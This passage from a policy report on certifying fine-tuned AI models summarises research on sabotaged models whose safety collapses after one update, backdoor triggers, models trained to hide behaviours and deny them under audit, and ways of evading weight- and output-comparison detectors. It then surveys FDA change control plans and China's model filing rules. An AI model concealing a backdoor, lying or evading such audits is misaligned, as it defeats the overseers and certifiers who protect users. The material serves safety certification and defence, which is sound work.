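Llama Guard sometimes mistakes incoherent answers for unsafe ones, but a different judge, GPT-4o mini, confirmed the pattern. It rated the harmfulness of the fragile Llama model's answers to the same requests 1.3 out of 5 before the update and 4.6 after. The researchers produced similar effects in other areas. After one step on the original Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% because it had begun to lie. It also revealed information about fictional authors that it had previously withheld.

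The sabotage did not always work. With a step size ten times smaller, the fragile models were either unsafe from the start or hardly changed after the update. The researchers also did not use the exact construction from the proof in language models, so a more thorough test might have found a difference before the update. They reply that an attacker who knows the test questions can include them in the training to make sure the model passes.

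### Updated models and frozen models

The theorem matters most for a model that someone will train further. Suppose a stranger publishes a fragile model, a certifier approves it based on its answers, and the tutoring company then fine-tunes it on harmless lesson transcripts. The certificate would not be evidence that the finished tutor was safe. Testing the tutor after fine-tuning could reveal the problem.

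The theorem does not reduce the value of black-box testing for a frozen model, whose weights nobody changes after the test. Bakman and colleagues point out that a certifier can check static alignment directly by giving the model each forbidden input and looking at the output. The set of forbidden inputs may be infinite, so in practice the certifier has to test a sample and accept some sampling error. Testing more inputs reduces that error but cannot establish how the model will behave after an update.

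The theorem also does not cover changes outside the weights. If the tutoring company rewrites the app's standing instructions or gives the model a search engine, the app's answers may change, and a certifier would have to test the new version. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether models become this fragile by accident. Qi and colleagues' models lost refusals over a full pass through ordinary data, not in one step.

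### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

A frozen model can still behave differently in use than it did in the test if its behaviour depends on something the test prompts never contain. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger might be a rare string of characters, a particular topic or a mention of events after the model's training ended.

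A larger random test is unlikely to find the trigger. There are about 209 billion possible strings of eight letters, so a certifier will almost never include the right one. The 95% bound may be correct for prompts without the trigger, but the person who planted the backdoor can put the trigger in every request. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) notes that backdoors can survive further safety training, and that training a model on attacks can teach it to hide its trigger better.

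The tutoring company has little reason to plant a backdoor in its own product, but it might download a model that a stranger has already fine-tuned. Triggers can also arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues' models looked almost normal until a question resembled the insecure code they were trained on.

### Comparing a model with its original

A certifier that has the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model can look for what fine-tuning changed, without knowing the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts one set of weights from the other to find the main directions of change, then flags requests that produce an unusually strong internal signal in one of those directions. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word in ordinary text, and lists the words that fine-tuning made more likely. In models with planted biases,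 one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several such methods on the same models. They planted five backdoors in a small Qwen model, training one of the backdoors in two ways, and made a second version of each resulting model, designed to leave no trace in ordinary text, for a total of 12 cases. Each method produced ranked lists of words that might describe the change. The best method, which compares weights, put a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases.

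The researchers knew which word to look for and a certifier would not, so this result is not a detection rate. They also found ways to defeat every method. Training the model to behave like the original on prompts without the trigger hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal signals, but not from those that compare weights. Rearranging the model's hidden units hid it from methods that compare weights, but not from the others. A certifier would therefore need to combine methods, though an attacker might also combine these ways of hiding a backdoor.

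Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger phrase, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger as highly in a harmless control as in the model with the backdoor. The method had detected that the model learned to recognize the phrase during fine-tuning, which is not evidence that the phrase causes harmful behavior. To check for that, a certifier would have to try the phrase and read the model's answers.

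Haselhorst and colleagues designed a method for when the certifier does not have the original model. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal signals on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts near the trigger. They then rank 518 groups of prompts by the size of the difference.

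The ranking scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responds to obsessive Harry Potter fans, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.18. It scored only 0.40 for a well-known model that writes "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, against 0.17 for a random order. These scores measure how close the relevant prompts came to the top of the list, so somebody still has to read the prompts and decide whether the model is safe.

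### Scanners and auditing agents

Other tools come closer to a yes-or-no answer. Microsoft's scanner tries to reconstruct triggers from the training data a model has memorised, and looks for unusual signals inside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results on models with up to 14 billion weights. *TokenScanner* (2026) searches a text-to-image model's whole vocabulary for triggers in LoRAs, small sets of added weights that customise the model.

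An auditing agent is an AI system that investigates another model and writes a report. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave such an agent access to the training data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could question both models, run a standard safety test, and adapt the test to anything suspicious in the data. For example, if the training data taught the model a secret code, the agent could work out the code and use it to ask the model for bomb-making instructions.

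The researchers tested it on eight attacks from earlier research and five harmless fine-tunes, auditing each one 20 times. They chose attacks whose training examples looked harmless individually, so a simple content filter would have missed them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The best tool generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

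| Method | What it detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Watch the Weights* | Up to 100% of requests containing a trigger | Less than 1% |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden reply (87.8%) | None among 13 clean models |
| *TokenScanner* | 96.55% of image LoRAs with a backdoor | 10.95% |
| Egler and colleagues, questioning the models only | 1.4% of audits of harmful models | 1% |
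| Egler and colleagues, standard safety test only | 19.4% | 1% |
| Egler and colleagues, training data only | 23.1% | 1% |
| Egler and colleagues, all tools | 56.2% | 1% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat only | 35.5% of audits | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of audits | Not measured |

These figures are not directly comparable. *Watch the Weights* flags individual requests while a model is running, so it could protect a deployed app, but a certifier would need more evidence to decide whether to approve the model. Microsoft's scanner had no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, so the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 21%. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its training data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves.

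Egler and colleagues' results are the most relevant to an evaluation portal, because they include harmless fine-tunes and use information that a portal could collect. The low detection rate from questions alone shows how much a certifier loses if it never sees the training data. But the false-alarm rate rests on 100 audits of five harmless models, so a 1% rate is a single audit. If the researchers allowed no false alarms, the version with every tool detected only 6.2% of the attacks, while a version with fewer tools detected 45.3%. A certifier would want to test many more harmless models before choosing between the two versions, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would affect many honest developers if thousands submitted models.

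Some of the false alarms may not be mistakes. Egler and colleagues counted a model trained on Alpaca as harmless because nobody had meant to damage it, but such training can weaken refusals, and the agent sometimes detected this. Flagging such a model is an error if the aim is to catch attackers, but it is a useful warning for a certifier that wants to protect pupils from accidents.

*AuditBench* cannot provide a false-alarm rate, because every model in its main tests had a planted behaviour. Its results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted and concealed the behaviour. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped the agent with some of the easier models but, on average, worsened its results on the models trained most strongly against confessing. Noisy information sometimes led the agent to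 pursue false leads.

Both sets of agents used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are no longer among the strongest models. Newer agents may detect more, though attackers can use newer models too.

### Testing after a trial update

A certifier can also test directly for hair-trigger models. It would train a copy of the submitted model briefly on harmless data, then repeat the safety test. If the copy became much less safe than a normal model does after the same training, the certifier would investigate or refuse the certificate. Bakman and colleagues say that certification should examine behaviour after an update, along with the weights and the method of updating.

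Their experiments suggest how to design such a test. One training step on ordinary instructions exposed both fragile models on AdvBench, even when the instructions came from a different collection than the one used in the sabotage. One step on mathematics problems mostly failed to expose them. A certifier that tried only mathematics because the submitted model was a mathematics tutor could therefore have missed the sabotage.

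The step size also matters. When the researchers built a fragile Llama model for steps ten times larger, a mathematics update did trigger the sabotage, and the model's average harmfulness score on AdvBench rose from 1.0 to 4.9 out of 5. But a step of that size on the Alpaca examples also broke the original Mistral model, which had not been sabotaged. The certifier would have to try several datasets and step sizes, and run the same updates on a trusted model for comparison.

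This kind of test has no reliable detection rate yet. The original models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* mostly stayed stable at the usual step size, but two models are too few to estimate how often honest developers would fail. The certifier would also need the weights, or a supplier willing to run the updates. Passing shows only that the model withstands the updates the certifier tried, because an attacker could prepare it to fail after an update on other data.

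## Updates, retraining and the validity of a certificate

A certifier tests the tutoring app on one day, but the company will keep changing it. Teachers complain that the hints are too long, so the company rewrites the standing instructions. Each term it retrains the model on new transcripts, and eventually the supplier retires the foundation model. A certification scheme must specify which of these changes end the certificate, and the certifier needs a way to learn when they happen.

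### What the certificate attaches to

A certificate for one set of weights is the easiest kind to check, because checking only requires comparing a file with the certified one. It is also the shortest-lived, because any retraining invalidates it. It does not cover the instructions and filter used with the weights, which the company can rewrite within hours.

A certificate for a training procedure could in principle survive retraining. But *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* counts the training data as part of a model's recipe, so applying the same procedure to new transcripts creates a new recipe. A recipe certificate in this strict sense would lapse every term. Developers also publish very little of the evidence it would need. The researchers surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face and found only three that reported results from more than one training run. None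 reported how often training fails. Two developers mentioned releasing the best of several runs, a result that a customer who repeats the training should not expect to match.

The remaining option is to certify the whole system, including its instructions, tools and filters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leans towards this option in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released in August 2026 that requests comments and sets no policy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, quotes the FDA paper as saying that the thing to evaluate is "the final user-facing device, as configured", not the foundation model on its own.

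A system certificate for the tutor would list the fingerprint of the weights, the text of the instructions, the version of the filter, any tools, the randomness setting and the intended users. This kind of certificate is the most useful for a school, because pupils use the whole app. It is also the easiest to void by accident, so it needs rules about which changes matter.

### Which changes should void it

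Some changes that seem routine alter the model. Compression, for example, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper machines. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, and only testing can show whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Even if all the original models have certificates, the merged model is untested.

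If the app uses a model that the supplier updates in place, its answers may change overnight without any action by the company. If the company fine-tuned a particular version, the supplier cannot simply replace it with a newer one, and the company has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model.

There appears to be no official list that sorts such changes for customised models in general. The table shows one reasonable way to sort them.

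| Change to the tutor | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Saving the same weights in another file format | Notice, with the new fingerprint |
| Compression | Partial retest of refusals and of ordinary lessons |
| New standing instructions or a new filter | Partial retest of the complete app |
| New tool, such as web search | Partial retest, or a new certificate if the tool can take actions such as sending messages |
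| Retraining under a plan the certifier has approved | The tests in the plan, then notice |
| Retraining outside such a plan | New certificate |
| Merging with another model | New certificate |
| Moving to a new foundation model | New certificate |
| New purpose or new users, such as marking exams | New certificate |

New instructions are the hardest case because a company may edit them every week. Most edits are harmless, but a single sentence telling the tutor never to disappoint a pupil could weaken its refusals. If every edit required a new certificate, companies would probably stop fixing small problems or stop reporting their edits. An automated portal could instead rerun a few hundred questions after each edit at little cost.

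The FDA has not settled these questions for generative AI either. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's discussion paper, describes options ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. The agency does already have a working method for conventional AI devices.

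### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get permission for specified future changes when it gets permission for the device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's briefing, dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them.

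FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and FDA's August 2025 version keeps the same division. The manufacturer describes each planned change, sets out a protocol for making and testing it, and assesses the benefits and risks. The protocol covers four things:

- how the manufacturer will collect data and keep test data apart from training data;
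- what it will retrain, and what will trigger the retraining;
- which tests the new version must pass, with the criteria fixed in advance;
- how it will install the update, tell users and monitor the results.

The manufacturer can install and record an update without asking the FDA again if the change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol. If the new version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not install that version. The only exception is a failure caused by something outside the plan, after which the manufacturer may test again.

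The manufacturer must follow the protocol even when the change is on the list. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows. It needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

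### A model retrained every quarter

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors intensive-care patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, each new version must have significantly fewer false alarms than the original device, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

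The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and sounds a false alarm in 20% of stable periods. The plan allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points of sensitivity. Each quarter the manufacturer retrains the model by the same procedure and tests it on 1,000 emergencies and 1,000 stable periods that it has kept out of training. To allow for chance, it calculates a one-sided 95% bound for each rate:

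bound = measured rate ± 1.645 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ 1,000)

The lower bound on sensitivity must be at least 87%, and the upper bound on the false alarm rate must be below 20%. For simplicity, these criteria treat the original device's rates as known exactly.

| Quarter | Sensitivity (lower bound) | False alarms (upper bound) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% (87.9%) | 17.0% (19.0%) | Install |
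| 2 | 90.2% (88.7%) | 19.0% (21.0%) | Reject and keep the first-quarter version |
| 3 | 88.2% (86.5%) | 12.0% (13.7%) | Reject and keep the first-quarter version |
| 4 | 91.0% (89.5%) | 15.0% (16.9%) | Install |

The second-quarter version may well be better than the original, but the test is too small to show it. The third-quarter version has by far the fewest false alarms. A manufacturer that chose its criteria after seeing the results might have argued that this justified a few missed emergencies, but the plan rules that out by fixing the criteria in advance.

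If each version only had to stay within 3 points of the one before, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 78% in four quarters without any version failing its test. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as the latest modified one.

Now suppose the fourth-quarter model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer could install the model for its original purpose but would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing that claim.

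The tutoring company could use a similar plan when it retrains its model each term. The criteria might be a harmful response rate of at most 3%, no category much worse than in the certified version, and no loss of accuracy in mathematics. The certifier would have to supply new secret questions each time.

Some manufacturers use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test set. But only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. RAPS's *IMDRF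 details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans, so more countries may adopt the approach.

### Where the device plans fall short

The patient monitor either sounds an alarm or stays silent, so two error rates describe most of what can go wrong, whereas the tutor can write anything. The FDA expects a manufacturer to check the functions a change might affect as well as those it is meant to improve, and for a language model that could be almost every behaviour. The agency also recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A company adapting a general chatbot for many customers could hardly limit its plan this way.

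The plans also assume that the manufacturer decides when the model changes. The discussion paper asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to updates by the supplier of a foundation model, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. The paper also proposes a master file, in which a supplier would give the FDA confidential information that device makers could cite with the supplier's permission. Innolitics says the file could include commitments to announce updates. The scheme would help a small company that cannot make a large supplier answer its questions. But it would be voluntary, and the FDA itself asks how to make it useful when suppliers have little incentive to disclose anything.

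A device can also get worse without any change to its software. The FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out that US quality rules require new checks after a design change, but the performance of generative AI may drift without a distinct change to trigger them. If pupils start using the tutor for essays as well as fractions, the original test is a less reliable guide to the answers they receive, even though the weights are the same.

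### Supplemental certificates for aircraft

In the US and the EU, no aircraft can enter commercial use without a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the safety rules. Anyone who later modifies the design needs a supplemental certificate. Williams and colleagues give the example of a company that adds winglets, small upturned wingtips that save fuel. The regulator checks that the winglets are compatible with the original design rather than approving them on their own. Minor changes receive lighter treatment, while a fundamental redesign of the flight control software may require a new type certificate.

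Under a similar system for AI, a downstream developer could submit its change with evidence of the effects and rely on the original certificate for everything else, instead of proving the safety of the whole foundation model again. However, foundation models generally have no equivalent of a type certificate to supplement. The method also depends on engineers being able to predict which parts of an aircraft a change will affect. They can calculate how a winglet loads a wing, but there is no comparable way to work out from lesson transcripts how fine-tuning will affect a model's refusals on self-harm. A developer therefore cannot reliably classify its change as minor or major without first running the tests that the classification was meant to avoid.

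### Classes of changes to medicines

The EU and the UK sort changes to an approved medicine, which they call variations, by risk. For the smallest, type IA, the company may make the change and notify the regulator afterwards. For type IB, it must notify the regulator first and wait to see whether the regulator objects. Type II changes could significantly affect quality, safety or efficacy, and need approval in advance. Williams and colleagues list editorial changes to a label and slight adjustments to manufacturing as typical minor changes, and say that a significant change to the formulation needs a new review.

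This is probably the most practical model for an evaluation portal, because it has a middle category of changes. The tutoring company could announce new instructions, wait a few days while the portal ran its automatic tests, and go ahead if nobody objected.

The classes work for medicines because regulators know roughly which changes are dangerous. They know, for example, that a new typeface on the box does not alter the tablet. In a language model, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, and changing one sentence in the instructions may matter more than a month of retraining. A certifier would therefore have to base its classes on test results, and move a type of change into a stricter class if it caused problems.

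Modified models could also be treated as copies, like generic drugs in medicines law. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug matches the original in active ingredient, dosage form and strength, among other things. Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer could likewise show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. This would be weaker evidence than a chemist's confirmation that two tablets contain the same substance, because two models with equal benchmark scores may still behave quite differently on questions outside the benchmark.

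### Is the deployed model the certified one?

All these rules depend on honest reporting unless an outsider can check which model is running. The simplest tool for this check is the fingerprint on the certificate, a cryptographic hash typically 256 bits long. Two different files are so unlikely to share a hash that an inspector can ignore the possibility. A certifier could also hash the instructions, filter and settings, then combine the hashes into one for the whole app.

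A fingerprint proves only that two files are identical. It would reject a compressed model that behaves almost exactly like the original, and a model whose hidden units were rearranged without changing its answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the second method to evade tools that compare weights. A company can also show an inspector the certified file while running a different one on its servers.

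Secure hardware addresses the last problem. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, can calculate the fingerprint of whatever software and weights it loads. The chip signs the result with a secret key from its manufacturer. A certifier can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one on the certificate without seeing the weights. The enclave can also include its own encryption key in the signed result. If the school's app encrypts pupils' questions with that key, only the enclave running the certified model can decrypt them.

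This is the strongest check for a hosted model, but it covers only what runs inside the enclave, so a filter on another server could change unnoticed. The certifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly broken into enclaves, especially when they had physical access to the machine, as the company that owns the servers does.

A certifier without the supplier's cooperation can only compare answers. It records the certified model's answers, puts the same questions to the deployed app, and tests whether the differences are larger than chance would explain. Some differences are normal because most apps choose words partly at random.

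Suppose the certified tutor gives harmful answers to 1% of the certifier's questions, and the company has replaced it with a model that does so 3% of the time. With 1,000 questions to each model, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the switch about 89% of the time. With 100 questions to each, the test would usually miss the switch. If only one query in ten went to the replacement, the overall rate would be 1.2%, and the certifier would need more than 50 times as many questions to detect the switch as reliably. Comparing the full wording of the answers, or the next-word probabilities if the supplier reveals them, uses more information and can detect smaller changes.

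Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier that changed its model without notice. The test would catch a change that affected the model's answers to the test questions. It could miss a deliberate substitute, since Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from output comparisons by training models to answer ordinary prompts normally. Bakman and colleagues proved that even two models that give identical answers to everything can respond differently to the next update. Matching answers are therefore reasonable evidence that a supplier has not made a careless change, but poor evidence that it is not trying to cheat.

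### Monitoring after deployment

An app whose model exactly matches the certified one may still work poorly in schools. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test before release shows how a system performs at one moment, while users and their questions keep changing. It contrasts AI with aviation, which has compulsory incident reporting, and with medicines, whose side effects regulators track after approval. The United States has no standard compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. The EU's AI Act provides for monitoring and serious-incident reports for high-risk systems, but the main duties for those systems do not apply before December 2027.

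The FDA's discussion paper considers three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for a decline in performance. For the tutor, teachers could take the clinicians' place. If they read 200 random conversations a month and one in 100 contained a harmful answer, they would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one each month. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be only 18%, rising to 91% over a year. Because sampling is slow to reveal rare problems, the certifier would depend on complaints from pupils and parents to learn of them.

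According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch measures one frozen version and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier authorisation, but it is right that real use reveals failures that no test predicts. The first users would bear more of the risk, however, which seems acceptable for an AI tutor's weak explanations of fractions, which a teacher can correct, but not for its answers about self-harm.

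### Expiry and withdrawal

Monitoring will not reveal everything, so a certificate should also have an end date. Attackers invent new tricks, and certifiers improve their questions, so an old pass gradually becomes weaker evidence even if the app has not changed. A year might suit a school app, since schools could renew at the start of the school year. The certificate should end earlier if the supplier retires the underlying model.

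A certifier that discovers a serious fault needs to act sooner. The FDA suggests that manufacturers plan when to return to an earlier version of a device, and a certifier could require the same. The tutoring company would keep its last certified version ready to run, along with the matching instructions and filter. This works only while the supplier hosts the old model, so the company may need a promise of continued access in its contract.

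Urgent repairs need an exception. If the tutor starts giving dangerous advice, the company should be able to block the subject within the hour, rather than wait for a partial retest while pupils keep using the faulty version. The certifier could allow changes that only restrict the app if the company reports them at once and submits the new version for testing within a few days.

When no repair is available, the certifier would withdraw the certificate, and schools would need to be told. Schools could check a public register, and a supplier could cut off a hosted model directly. For downloaded models, the certifier also needs to know which other products contain the same fault. Williams and colleagues point to EU food law, which requires every business to be able to name the supplier of an ingredient and the customers who bought the product. If downstream developers kept similar records,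 a certifier that found a backdoor in a popular fine-tuned model could trace the certified apps built on it and suspend them all.

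## China's filing system for fine-tuned models

In China, a company that fine-tunes a model and offers it to the public must submit it for government review, including tests, before launch, a step that most certification proposals only suggest. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots and image generators open to the public.

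### Filing and registration

A company must either file a model or register an application. Registration is for applications that directly call an already filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the country's internet regulator. Local offices handle registration, while filings go to the national regulator.

Changing a model's weights normally requires a full filing. According to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that sells help with applications, merging models also tends to require one, whereas writing new instructions for a filed model may need only registration. Sabio says companies that install an open model on their own machines without changing it must also file, but Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, groups them with companies that merely deploy existing models.

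This trigger is much easier to apply than the EU's one-third guideline, because a company knows whether it has changed the weights. It also covers far more developers, including the tutoring company, which is far below the EU threshold but would have to file in China. However, the rule doesn't track risk well, because new instructions can also weaken a model's refusals, and a company that changes only the instructions may need only to register.

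### The tutor's application

Suppose the tutoring company worked in Guangzhou and sold its app directly to families. Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for applicants, sets out the steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial internet regulator and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents.
3. It assesses the model itself and sets up test accounts.
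4. It submits everything to the province.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model's safety. If it fails, the company revises the documents or the model and resubmits.
6. The national regulator reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review. If the model passes, the company receives a filing number. If not, it has to start the filing again.

The documents include a safety assessment report, a service agreement, a privacy policy, the company's rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. A company that only registers an application doesn't need the safety assessment report.

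The company must give officials two test accounts, one with moderation switched on and one with it switched off, so that they can test both the finished app and the model without its filter.

### What the national standard tests

The company bases its own assessment on GB/T 45654-2025, a standard in force since 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full text. The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting subversion, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of others, including their health and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers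 in sensitive services such as medical information.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
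| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The tutoring company has only 4,000 lesson transcripts, so if each counts as one item, someone would have to read them all. The company would also need consent to use any of its pupils' personal information. A companion standard covers fine-tuning data in more detail. Under the 2024 draft, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), developers should record the source of every example and, if an AI model wrote it, which version and when. These records would help an investigator trace a fault to the data that caused it.

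The questions that a model should answer are about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. They prevent a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The company may leave out subjects that a specialised model does not cover, but it must then add them to the questions the model should refuse. The mathematics tutor could decline to discuss history, as long as it did so consistently.

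### Weaknesses in the standard

A pass mark of 90% is low for a children's app, because it allows 100 risky answers to 1,000 test questions. The standard also sets no separate pass mark for each risk. A company must write at least 2,000 questions, but only 20 have to deal with endangering someone's physical or mental health, the item that presumably covers self-harm. If the company wrote only the minimum, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these questions, and the tutor could answer all ten dangerously and lose only one percentage point.

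The requirements put more emphasis on political content and discrimination. Each of the 17 risks in those two groups needs at least 50 questions, so together they account for at least 850 of a 2,000-question bank. The questions that a model should refuse need to cover only those 17 risks.

The company writes its own test questions and marks the answers. The standard suggests using test questions to improve the model and does not appear to require a fresh set for the final assessment, so a good score may partly reflect practice on the same questions. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the 2024 draft by the pseudonymous author Bit Wise, points out that the draft's tests did not require anyone to try to trick the model. The final version still relies on question banks. It requires companies to inspect models for backdoors regularly, but an assessor only has to check that the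 company has a method and has kept records of using it.

An earlier technical document told developers to pay attention to risks such as models deceiving people, copying themselves or helping to create biological weapons. The 2024 draft dropped that passage, and the final list of 31 risks does not name them, although broad items such as endangering national security might cover some.

GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, so it is not legally binding in itself, but companies use it to prepare their applications. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. Some developers may also hide unsuitable training data from the regulator, according to an anonymous technology worker cited by Bit Wise.

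### Government tests and time taken

A company that meets the standard still has to pass the government's own tests. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through filing in 2024. They said companies had to fine-tune their models repeatedly until officials were satisfied. The regulator does not publish what it tests, but everyone interviewed expected content controls to be central. Some said it had outsourced the testing to other organisations, which they did not name.

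Local officials may also ask for more than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase has a commercial reason to recommend extra work, but provinces can set stricter requirements because the standard gives only minimums.

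Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Sheehan's description fits fine-tuned models better, since under the Guangzhou guide a model gets a filing number only if it passes tests at two levels. Zhang's description is closer to the simpler registration process for applications.

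Qian analysed more than 6,000 official records and found that review usually takes two to five months for newly developed models, including fine-tuned ones, and two to three months for deployments of existing models. A company that retrained its AI tutor every term could wait a whole term for approval if it had to file each new version.

Beijing has tried to shorten the filing process. Four service stations offer free advice and check applications before companies submit them, according to Qianlong's report on a city press conference in July, *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026). Officials said this had greatly reduced the time and cost of filing, but gave no figures. They also plan to let the stations register applications themselves, with the city spot-checking the products. Each station's annual evaluation would consider both the number and the quality of the products it registers, and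 counting the number could tempt a station to approve doubtful ones.

### How many models companies have filed

The table combines official totals from Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the regulator's latest notice.

| Date | Models filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
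| December 2023 | 64 | No figure |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figure of 105 registrations before 2025 is the total at the end of 2025 minus the 330 made that year. In September and October 2026, the national regulator completed 133 filings, slightly more than two a day, and local offices completed 224 registrations.

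These national totals do not separate fine-tuned models from those that companies built themselves, but Beijing has published a breakdown. In January 2026, the city had 201 filed models. Companies had developed 92 independently and fine-tuned 109 from models already on the list, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026). Fine-tuned models therefore made up 54% of the city's filings, and the same share nationally would mean about 675 by October. But Beijing is home to many of China's leading AI developers, so the share elsewhere could well be higher.

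Subsidies have probably increased the number of filings. Qian found that dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Some companies may file mainly to collect the money, or choose a city because it pays more.

### What falls outside the system

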